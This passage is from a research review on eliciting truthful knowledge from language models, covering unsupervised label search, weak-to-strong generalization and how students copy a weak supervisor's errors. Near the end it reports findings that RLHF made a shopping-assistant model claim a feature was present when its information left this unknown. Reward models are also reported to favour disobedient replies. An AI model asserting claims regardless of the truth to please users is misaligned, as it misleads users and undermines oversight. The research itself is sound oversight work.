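The sum is the mutual predictability of the labels, and *α* is its weight, which starts at 50. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, both labeled "true". Without the contradiction term, the search could get a high score by giving every statement the same label.

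The search builds up a set of labels step by step, because trying every possible set would take far too long. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a statement, gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less and less often as the search goes on. It can also correct earlier labels.

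The objective favors concepts that the model can easily infer from examples and apply accurately. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.95 when they follow political leaning, but only 0.7 when they follow factual correctness, because it lacks many of the relevant facts. The log probabilities sum to about −51 and −357 nats, so the search favors political leaning by a wide margin. If the model had enough factual knowledge to give each correct label 0.97, the sum would be about −30 and the search would favor factual correctness. A search can therefore miss truth because the model lacks factual knowledge, even if it can easily infer the concept of truth from examples.

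Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the base model on the labels it had produced. The table compares the accuracy of these models with that of CCS and of models fine-tuned on external labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct) | 67.0% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct) | 63.0% |
| More helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's) | 53.0% |
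| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct) | not reported |

The result on misconceptions is the best evidence in this literature that truth can be more salient than popular belief. The labels the search found were nearly as good as the official ones. Popular belief satisfies the rule against contradictions just as well, but a search that returned it would have marked many of the myths as true. Llama 3.1 70B achieved this result with a prompt that mentioned neither a professor nor myths.

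Some of the success may come from the wording of the benchmark's answers, but probably not all of it, because the classifiers described earlier that relied on the answers alone reached only 69% and 83% on other versions of the task. The model may also have seen the questions and answers in pretraining. Wen and colleagues consider this less likely because direct prompting scored only about 60%. But direct prompting also failed to bring out what the model knew about mathematics, so it could equally have failed to bring out memorised answers.

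When all of ICM's initial labels were wrong, its accuracy on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model dropped only moderately, so the search can recover the truth even from a bad start. ICM's labels also worked better as examples in a prompt than other labels with the same number of errors placed at random. Its errors seem to follow the model's own concept of correctness, as one would expect if the search returns a concept already in the model.

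On helpfulness, the "correct" test labels were majority votes among four people. On this task, the search predicted what people in general would say better than training on one annotator's labels did. Human judgment is the target here, so finding it counts as success.

### Where base models beat people, and where the search fails

In the gender task, the model read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which the man had written. Five people given the same task got 60% right on the test posts. When prompted with the labels found by the search, the model got about 80% right, the same as with correct labels. It scored much lower when prompted with the people's labels.

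So the search didn't return the answers an ordinary reader would give. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a model where people are unreliable, but the test favored truth. On the 48 training pairs, people were right only 53.8% of the time, which is close to guessing. If their errors had no common pattern, the search had almost no supervisor's rule to find. A fairer test would use people who are confidently wrong in the same way.

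The search's failure on poems that mention the sun, described in the first section, suggests that it would also miss a supervisor's private quirks, such as a dislike of semicolons, because it has no labels to reveal them. If such a search does return a supervisor's errors, they will be ones that many people share.

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM are needed. One simpler method they studied, bootstrapped prompting, feeds a model's own answers back to it as examples for several rounds. According to Canavan and colleagues, this often produces labels about as accurate as ICM's while using much less compute.

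Nothing outside the model corrects errors in bootstrapping. If the first round slightly favours a popular misconception, the next prompt contains examples that support it. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their techniques may fail in real applications "where some consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong", which is when a supervisor's judgment differs from the truth.

### A professor, exclamation marks and politics

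Canavan and colleagues compared the effects of several distractions on the same task. Each prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked whether the first solution was more correct. They then altered the prompts in ways unrelated to which solution was right.

| Alteration | Typical loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor agrees with one solution, chosen at random | more than 10 points |
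| One solution has extra punctuation | less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | less than 2 points |

The figures apply to most of the methods, which included direct prompting, bootstrapped prompting, CCS and the principal-component method. They suggest that a stated opinion is more salient than a conspicuous difference in style. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis because their only measure of salience is the damage each feature does.

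A loss of ten points is also much smaller than a complete switch to the professor's answers would produce, since a method that always sided with the professor would be right half the time. A drop from 80% to 70%, for example, would fit a method that sided with the professor on a third of the problems and worked as before on the rest. Siding with the professor is also reasonable for a model that can't solve a problem, because professors are usually right about school mathematics and nothing in the prompt indicates that this one is guessing.

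The test on political statements described in the first section involves no such authority. Its claims come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Some methods returned political leaning when the prompt asked for factual correctness. One of them was a probe trained on correct labels for number comparisons, so training on a few easy facts was not enough to make it track truth.

Missing knowledge may be part of the explanation, as in the example with nats. A model can recognise a left-wing claim from its subject and vocabulary, but to judge whether a politician's unemployment figure is correct, it must have learned the real one, and a model with 8 billion parameters often won't have. It would be useful to repeat the test using only claims the model demonstrably gets right.

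The exception was a group of methods that combine many probes. Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most salient concept wasn't truth, truth might be among the next few. They took the first 128 or 256 principal components and added up their scores. In one version, each component's sign depended on whether it agreed with the combined result so far. In another, components that did well on the number comparisons got more weight.

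These ensembles followed factual correctness on the political statements but failed on a second dataset, where the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit. Like most other methods, they tracked general toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. Only bootstrapped prompting avoided this, but it had failed on the political statements. No method passed both tests, and without labels a user wouldn't know which one to trust.

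### Opinions that appear nowhere in the prompt

Alice's opinion and the professor's were both in the prompt, so the model only had to read them. A student trained on a supervisor's labels has to draw on what pretraining taught it about people to predict the supervisor's opinion of a new statement. An opinion in the prompt is clearly very salient, but this is little evidence of how salient an opinion would be if the model had to work it out.

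Political leaning is a partial substitute for a supervisor's judgment. If a supervisor were so partisan that they judged every left-wing claim true and every right-wing claim false, their judgments would match the leaning labels exactly. Nearly every method would then have found those judgments rather than the truth, even with nobody's opinion in the prompt. Real partisans are less consistent and agree with their opponents about most ordinary facts. The TruthfulQA result suggests the opposite, because the search favored the truth over beliefs that a typical supervisor might well hold. The two tests can't be compared directly because they used different methods and models of different sizes.

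Nobody has yet run a search of this kind on statements that an actual supervisor has judged and compared its results with both the truth and the supervisor's answers. The 1,000 statements in the earlier example would work if the model knows the right answers. The 920 uncontroversial ones would show which side of the result means "true", which CCS can't determine by itself. The comparison would then depend on the 80 misconceptions, which are a small sample. If the results matched the truth on 48 of them (60%), that would still be within two standard errors of an even split.

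## Fine-tuning on labels from a weaker model

Fine-tuning experiments can show what a student learns from a supervisor, which a search without labels can't do because it has no supervisor. Most of these experiments use a small language model as the supervisor, because it takes little compute to run and makes many mistakes on questions whose correct answers the researchers already know.

### A small supervisor and a large student

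Nearly all of this work follows the design of Burns and colleagues, which needs three fine-tuned models:

1. The supervisor is a small base model fine-tuned on correct labels. It then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. The student is a larger base model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels.
3. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Its accuracy is an estimate of what the larger model can do.

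The performance gap recovered (PGR), which earlier served as a score for probes, takes this form for students:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

A student that copied the supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0, and one that did as well as the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, or 100%. One of the paper's side experiments, on classifying images, gives a worked example. The supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student was a linear classifier that used the activations of a much better network. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so

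PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 42%.

With a smaller network, the student reached only 60.7%, but the ceiling was just 63.7%, so the PGR was 58%. A higher PGR therefore doesn't always mean a more accurate student.

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about ten million.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
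|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Best first move in a chess puzzle | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size |
| Which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, although the training rewarded them only for matching the supervisor's labels. In the chatbot task, known as reward modelling, the correct labels are themselves human preferences, so the low PGR there is little evidence about truth. It does suggest that the preferences of OpenAI's raters weren't very salient to the base models.

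Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language questions by adding a confidence loss, which replaces the supervisor's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − *α*) × supervisor's label + *α* × student's current answer.

The student's answer counts as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", with the cut-off set so that half of each batch counts as true. The weight *α* rises from zero over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor gives the goldfish myth a 90% probability of being true, but the student's answer is "false". The target is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225, so training pushes the student towards "false" despite the label.

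With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. The loss strengthens whichever answer the student already rates as more likely, whether or not it is true, so it would also strengthen the supervisor's mistakes if the student had learned those first. Its success with large students therefore suggests that their early predictions were more accurate than the labels.

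### Replications on open models

These results date from December 2023, and even the largest student, the base version of GPT-4, is now old. The main replications used much smaller students. In 2024, EleutherAI fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. The confidence loss beat the ordinary loss on 16 of them, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. This is consistent with the original result, which also showed little benefit from the confidence loss for models of about this size.

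In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a larger replication with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. All the students trained with the confidence loss.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
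| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling | 86.3% |

These averages imply a PGR of about 46%. A fair comparison needs the test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The students gave the correct answer to 71.9% of these questions and the supervisor's wrong answer to the rest.

This is some of the most direct evidence that a student can favour truth over its supervisor's judgment. However, the figure is an average over many tasks, and the confidence loss probably raised it. It also depends on the supervisor being a small language model, whose mistakes may be unusually hard to copy.

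### Copying mistakes

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that was always right would agree with it on 70% of questions. A student that was right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, would agree with it on only 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). In the experiments, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so student and supervisor must have made some of the same mistakes.

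Both models can get a hard question wrong independently, so a shared mistake isn't always a copied one. Changes during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student hadn't yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising individual labels.

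On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Developers couldn't do this, because finding the best moment requires correct labels. The rise and fall in PGR resembles the earlier example with nats, in which the truth rule lost its initial advantage.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels. The trend was strongest on the questions the supervisor got wrong. This may be because truth is more salient in larger models, or because large models have trouble imitating small ones, at least with limited data. Studies of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce another's outputs, have also found that networks are surprisingly bad at this. Either effect would raise PGR, but only the first would be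 reassuring for cases where the supervisor is human.

### Evidence that salience matters

If salience helps a student learn the truth, making a task more salient should raise PGR. Burns and colleagues tested this on reward modelling. Before training a student on the supervisor's labels, they gave it extra language-model training on the conversations and replies, without indicating which replies people had preferred. PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. But some of the replies came from people or stronger models, so the student may also have learned what a good reply looks like. The researchers didn't measure salience separately before and after the extra training.

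They did measure how training on the supervisor's labels changed the activations of students on the language tasks.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, then a linear probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to decode, closing 60% of the gap between the first and last rows. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the student's own answers, so the student represented some correct answers that it didn't give. This fits the results for the quirky models, whose activations also encoded the truth while they gave Bob's answers. But a second probe, trained to predict the supervisor's mistakes, might have improved just as much. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that the truth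 became more accessible relative to the supervisor's judgment.

Few-shot prompting gave similar results. With five examples labelled by the supervisor, the largest students did at least as well as students fine-tuned in the ordinary way, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did best. Five labels are enough to indicate the task but far too few to reveal a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes, so the student has less chance to learn them. Many of the tasks may have appeared in some form in the pretraining data, which the researchers suspect helps prompting more than fine-tuning.

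EleutherAI tried to rely more heavily on salience and had little success. It trained probes on the middle layer of Llama 3 8B, using the supervisor's labels and a strong weight penalty, but they did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on many datasets. Removing the 10% of labels that the probes disagreed with most didn't help either. EleutherAI also had the student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels. Many rounds of this might lead to whatever function is most salient to the student, but two rounds brought no consistent improvement.

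In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect changed during pretraining. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B, and the supervisors were models of about a billion parameters. They judged how helpful or harmless a reply was. The earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors. Later checkpoints did better than their supervisors, until accuracy levelled off and fluctuated. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, the accuracy of a linear probe on a checkpoint accounted for about 90% of the variation in how well it did as a student.

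That number supports salience less strongly than it appears to, because the student in these experiments was itself a linear classifier on frozen activations. The student and the probe differed mainly in whose labels they learned from, so a close relationship between them was almost guaranteed. The experiment does show that a student of this kind can improve on its supervisor only if pretraining has made the concept decodable. The late fluctuations might be related to mode-hopping, although Yao and colleagues attribute them to label errors.

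### Same error rate, different mistakes

The experiments in the paper's appendix on label errors give the most direct evidence on whether a student learns the truth or the supervisor's judgment, because they vary how easily the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes. In the first, Burns and colleagues ran a mid-sized model on science questions and saved its activations. The student was a linear probe on the full activations, and the supervisors were probes on only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 numbers in them. A student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the remaining numbers. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 13,000 others.

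| How the errors arose | Could the student predict them? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor used only some of the numbers | yes | the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor |
| The researchers flipped correct labels at random, matching the supervisors' accuracy | no | the student was much more accurate than its labels |
| The researchers added random flips to the labels of the 300-number supervisor | only the supervisor's own errors | the student was about as accurate as that supervisor without the flips |

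In the last row, much as in the example of 1,000 statements, the student corrected the random slips but kept the systematic errors. In the main fine-tuning experiments, the researchers also added random noise to a supervisor's labels, hoping that the student would copy them less. The student did, but it didn't become more accurate.

Linear probes don't have much of a pretrained preference for truth, so the second experiment fine-tuned whole models. The researchers started from correct labels and changed some of them to match the error rate of a real supervisor. They chose which labels to change in several ways:

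- at random
- on the longest questions
- on the shortest questions
- on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident
- on the questions where the ceiling model was most confident and right.

PGR varied widely across these sets of labels and the real supervisor's, although all had the same error rate. On the three datasets examined, a student trained on the real supervisor's labels usually improved for a while before it began to copy mistakes. Students began copying mistakes much sooner when the mistakes were on the longest questions. When the mistakes were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

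The result for long questions doesn't depend on any representation of a supervisor's beliefs. No person thinks that long questions have the opposite answer, and nothing in pretraining would have led the model to expect this. The model only needed to detect length. A mistake can therefore be easy to copy even if the student has no concept of the person who makes it.

### Writing the supervisor's label into the prompt

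The third experiment made the supervisor's answers as easy as possible to copy. Burns and colleagues gave every prompt an extra sentence in which a speaker stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could match every training label by repeating the word "correct" or "incorrect" from that sentence.

| Training | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the label in the prompt |
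|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, students copied the supervisor almost perfectly and gained nothing from what they knew. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its average gain was small. The copying is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. If the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, each label gives an average of 0.61 nats of evidence for copying over telling the truth, so a 20-nat initial advantage for truth would disappear after about 33 labels.

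This shows that a pretrained model's knowledge doesn't prevent it from learning the supervisor's rule when that rule is easy enough to follow. But the student only had to repeat a word it could see, as in the searches that returned Alice's opinion, so results with a real supervisor should fall between those of this experiment and those of the original tasks.

### Whose text the student was pretrained on

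How readily a model would imitate a human supervisor's mistakes depends partly on its pretraining. The students were pretrained mainly to predict human text, which did little to encourage features for the mistakes of a small language model. Future models will learn from human text and also have human supervisors, so the concern about imitation saliency applies to them. Burns and colleagues warn that, because of this difference, their results may be better than those developers will get with human supervisors.

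They conjecture that if two students are equally good at a task, the one that is better at imitating the supervisor will learn less of the truth. The experiment with labels in the prompt supports this in an extreme case. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, but this may not hold for human supervisors, because larger models are generally better at predicting people even if they are worse at imitating small models.

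Another difference between the experiments and the future problem favours truth. The pretraining data probably contained many questions like those in the tasks, along with good answers. This may have made the correct answers easier to bring out than knowledge that people have never written down. The image experiment avoids this problem because its students' networks were pretrained on unlabelled pictures, and PGR was still 42 to 58%. But it can't address imitation saliency, because that pretraining gave the networks no practice at predicting AlexNet either.

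### Supervisors that make the same mistakes as the student

Goel and colleagues tested whether students gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. On yes-or-no questions, two models with 90% accuracy would agree 82% of the time by chance. The researchers therefore calculated

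similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each answer.

Across the pairs of models and tasks, the more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, since a student has more to gain from a supervisor that is much more accurate. Controlling for these differences weakened the correlation to −0.35. This is a modest relationship, accounting for about 12% of the remaining variation, and it doesn't establish that similarity causes the smaller gains.

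Even without imitating its supervisor, a student can make similar mistakes, which can limit how much it improves on the supervisor. For example, if a base model has already learned the myth that goldfish have a memory of only a few seconds, it can't correct labels that repeat the myth.

The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two hard benchmarks and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. The trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. If it continues, a capable model will be less able to correct the mistakes of another capable model that supervises it.

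### Which mistakes a student can absorb

Several theories predict which mistakes a student will inherit. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025) treat fine-tuning as learning a linear function of fixed features. They predict that a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that can be expressed through the student's principal features, roughly those that vary consistently across examples.

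Their simplest example makes the idea concrete. The correct answer is a number *y* with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The supervisor can't observe *y* directly, only a mixture of *y* and an unrelated quantity *z*, which also has variance 1. When the mixture is 60% signal by variance, the supervisor's best prediction is

0.6*y* + 0.49*z*.

The weaker model's error is −0.4*y* + 0.49*z*, so its average squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student has a feature for *y* but none for *z*, so it learns 0.6*y*, and its average squared error is 0.16. If the task were only to classify *y* as positive or negative, the student would always be right.

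The student can do this even while fitting the supervisor's training labels almost perfectly. It has many other features that are essentially random noise, and it can combine them to match the *z* part of each label. Those combinations have almost no effect on new examples.

Now suppose the student also has a feature for *z*, which in this example is the supervisor's misconception. That feature lets the student reproduce the supervisor's whole prediction, so with enough labels its error rises back to 0.40. A student with a feature for truth can therefore still learn the misconception if it also has a feature for the misconception.

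Xue and colleagues turned the theory into a score that needs no correct labels for the task. It estimates how much the student can learn that the supervisor can't, and higher scores predict larger student errors. The score correlated strongly with students' errors in experiments with 52 language models, including some experiments in which the researchers fine-tuned the whole student. However, it compares what the two models can express and doesn't indicate which of two expressible rules a student will learn first.

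The same reasoning explains why equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The student does better when the largest part of the supervisors' errors lies outside what it can represent. Choosing the most accurate supervisor can therefore be a mistake if the student easily learns its few errors.

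### Improvement without salience

A positive PGR doesn't always mean that truth was salient. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that a student can outperform its supervisor even when both are linear models with the same features and the same training method. This happens when the number of labels is in an intermediate range. With too few, the student doesn't learn the task, and with too many, it also learns the errors that the supervisor picked up from noisy data. The paper cites a 2025 distillation study by Busbridge and others, which found that language models also lose their advantage over the supervisor when they are trained on too many of its labels.

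Averaging can also produce an improvement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student is more likely to do better if it approximates the supervisor's posterior mean, which is roughly an average over versions of the supervisor that training could have produced. As with the majority vote among chess players, averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between versions.

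A student whose accuracy rises from 70% to 75% may have only smoothed out its supervisor's random errors. To show that it learned to predict the truth rather than the supervisor's judgment, researchers need to test it on supervisor mistakes that it could have predicted. The experiments with equal error rates do this with artificial mistakes, but most studies report only overall accuracy.

### Questions unlike the training questions

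Developers mainly want a student to tell the truth on questions that its supervisor can't judge, and these may also differ from the training questions in other ways. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that rely on misleading clues. In the standard example, a classifier learns to recognise cows partly by the pasture around them, so it has trouble with a cow in a desert. Their theory covers regression with fixed features. If examples like the cow in a desert are as common in the data the supervisor labels as in the data it learned from, the student always improves on the supervisor, given enough labels. If the two proportions differ, the student can fail to improve on the supervisor even with unlimited labels. The improvement is larger when student and supervisor represent the clues differently, which fits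 the results on similar mistakes.

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that students often did worse than their supervisors when the test data differed from the training data. Models can also generalize poorly from correct labels. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on hard puzzles than before the training, or slightly worse. But on ordinary language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

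Li and Cai prove that developers cannot, in general, predict from unlabelled data whether a student will improve on its supervisor, even for simple linear students. In their example, each input has three independent features, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and the student, which can't represent *v*, learns 2*u* + *z*. Both of the possible truths below are consistent with these inputs, labels and student.

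| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½*u* + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½*u* − *v* | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than the supervisor in the first case and better in the second, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which case applies. A few correct labels often can, but they are hardest to get for the questions on which people most need the student's help.

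## Fine-tuning on ambiguous labels and on human ratings

When two rules fit most of the labels, which one a student learns first depends on something other than the labels. Researchers have studied this mostly with features much simpler than truth, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. With simple features, they can set exactly how often the two rules disagree and measure, before fine-tuning, how easy each feature is to extract from the model.

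### Extractability and evidence

Lovering, Jha and colleagues found in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021) that two numbers largely predict which of two features a fine-tuned model relies on. The first is how extractable one feature is compared with the other. They measured extractability by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send someone a feature's labels when both sides train the same classifier on the labels already sent.

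Suppose a researcher sends 100 labels in blocks of 10, 20 and 70. The first block takes one bit per label, because the classifier has learned nothing yet. For an easy feature, the rate might fall to 0.2 bits per label in the second block and 0.1 in the third, for a total of 10 + 4 + 7 = 21 bits. For a hard feature, it might fall only to 0.9 and then 0.6, for a total of 10 + 18 + 42 = 70 bits. With enough labels, a classifier could reach the same accuracy on both features, so accuracy alone would not show that one was harder to learn.

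The second number is the share of training examples that separate the two features. In one of their 20 datasets, the model had to learn whether a sentence's verb agreed with its subject. In most of the training data, the grammatical sentences had a singular noun just before the verb, so a model could do well by checking for that noun. The researchers then added ungrammatical sentences with a singular noun there, at rates from 0% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model learned the grammatical rule almost perfectly.

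The language models needed fewer examples separating the grammatical rule from the shortcut when the rule was more extractable relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the number of examples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical rule was easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even if every training example fit both.

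In these experiments, the intended rule fits every label and the shortcut sometimes fails. The roles are swapped when a supervisor makes systematic errors, because the supervisor rule fits nearly every label and truth is the "shortcut" that fails on the misconceptions. If the result carries over, it would take more misconceptions to switch a student to the supervisor rule if truth were highly extractable, and few if the two features were equally extractable. In one test, a small network trained from scratch on number sequences learned the rule that always worked when only 0.1% of the data (about 200 of 200,000 examples) separated that rule from the shortcut.

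A model can also represent a feature long before it tends to rely on it. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, pretrained on different amounts of text. The models represented both grammatical and surface features after relatively little pretraining, but they began to rely more on the grammatical ones only after more than a billion words. Models might likewise represent truth well before they tend to rely on it, which would fit the finding that larger student models copy fewer of a weak supervisor's mistakes.

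### Facts that fine-tuning can build on

Work on current models supports the link between extractability and fine-tuning, though the experiments didn't include a competing rule. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned a model to say that Paris has a crab as its emblem in an invented novel, without mentioning continents, and then asked about Munich's emblem.

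They did this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. The new labels extended better to places left out of training when a linear probe could read the original answer more accurately before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The correlations with the models' accuracy when asked for the original fact were weaker (0.63 to 0.74). So the difference between presence and salience also appears with real facts in large models, where a model can state a fact reliably and still have it in a form that fine-tuning doesn't build on.

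The models' mistakes also suggest that fine-tuning uses what the probe reads, including where the probe is wrong. The probe's three top answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The original model's own three top answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. But the experiment did not test whether a student would learn a fact or somebody's opinion of it, because the student could only find the intended rule or fail to find it.

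Lovering and colleagues also left open whether extractability causes a model to use a feature. Yang and Park (2026) addressed this question in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* by changing the representation directly. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the positions of cities, varying only the random seed. The models reached nearly the same pretraining loss, but after fine-tuning on a new geometry task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%.

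Yang and Park then trained two of the poor models to match the internal activations of a good one. After the same fine-tuning, these models reached 28% and 27%. Training them to match the good model's outputs instead left them at about 7%, although it made their predictions more similar to the good model's. The effect was smaller in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. This is good causal evidence that the pretrained representation affects what fine-tuning finds. Two base models with the same loss and similar answers might therefore learn different rules from the same supervisor.

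### Instructions and internet personas

Experiments on reward models test concepts closer to truth and human judgment. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models to choose which of two replies better followed an instruction, then tested them on a different kind of instruction. They used 69 pairs of training and test sets in eight categories.

Most changes of subject or difficulty reduced accuracy only slightly. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on Python problems achieved 84% accuracy on questions about American history. Two of the categories tested whether models had learned to judge if a reply follows instructions, by separating instruction-following from things that usually go with it. One instruction, in simplified form, asks for an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. Models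 trained on ordinary instructions and exam questions often preferred the disobedient reply. They also favoured replies that repeated common misconceptions, and accurate replies when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

Clymer and colleagues think that the models had learned to recognise replies from a persona that resembles internet text. They compared the fine-tuned model with a rule that picks whichever reply the original model assigns a higher probability. The fine-tuned model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test examples but chose the correct reply on only 66%. The reward model's last layer starts with random weights, so it has no built-in tendency to favour probable text.

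If the models had learned to rely on probable text only because it was a useful clue in the training data, they should have relied on it more when it worked better there, but the correlation was weak (0.2). The researchers suggest instead that features common in pretraining are more salient, though they describe their evidence for this as weak. The persona is also distinct from the supervisor, since someone who asked for lower-case letters would not approve of capitals.

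The experiment is still useful because the training labels were mostly compatible with both concepts. Models that generalised to misconceptions did so without a supervisor having marked those misconceptions as true. Larger models did better on ordinary changes of subject but not on the tests that separated the concepts. Mean-difference directions worked better than fine-tuning overall but were near or below chance on six of the 15 hardest tests. The models are from 2023, so the specific failures may be out of date.

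### Errors in human supervision

Fine-tuning on bad answers can make a model worse. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe when just 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. The original model had done almost perfectly on the same tests, so fine-tuning could hardly improve it but could make it much worse. The students in Goel and colleagues' replication started out less accurate than their supervisors, so they had more room to improve. However, a positive PGR doesn't show that training improved a student, because PGR doesn't depend on the student's accuracy before training.

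The errors in the GPT-4o experiment came from constructed data and may not resemble the mistakes people make. Real human labels can also limit a model's performance, since Wen and colleagues got better results from labels found by their search than from crowdworkers' labels. Neither comparison shows whether the students had learned a human belief, because noise or damage to other abilities could also lower accuracy.

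A person who labels a statement says whether it is true, but a person who rates a reply may only say how satisfying it is. Reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more likely, so it can favor a false reply that is more satisfying than a true one.

### Claims that no longer follow the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. "Bullshit" is used in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. A model acted as a shopping assistant for a user who could see only the prices of three products. The model's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown.

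The table gives the claims of Llama 3 8B before and after the training.

| The assistant's information | Claims the feature is present | Expresses uncertainty | Claims the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Missing | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
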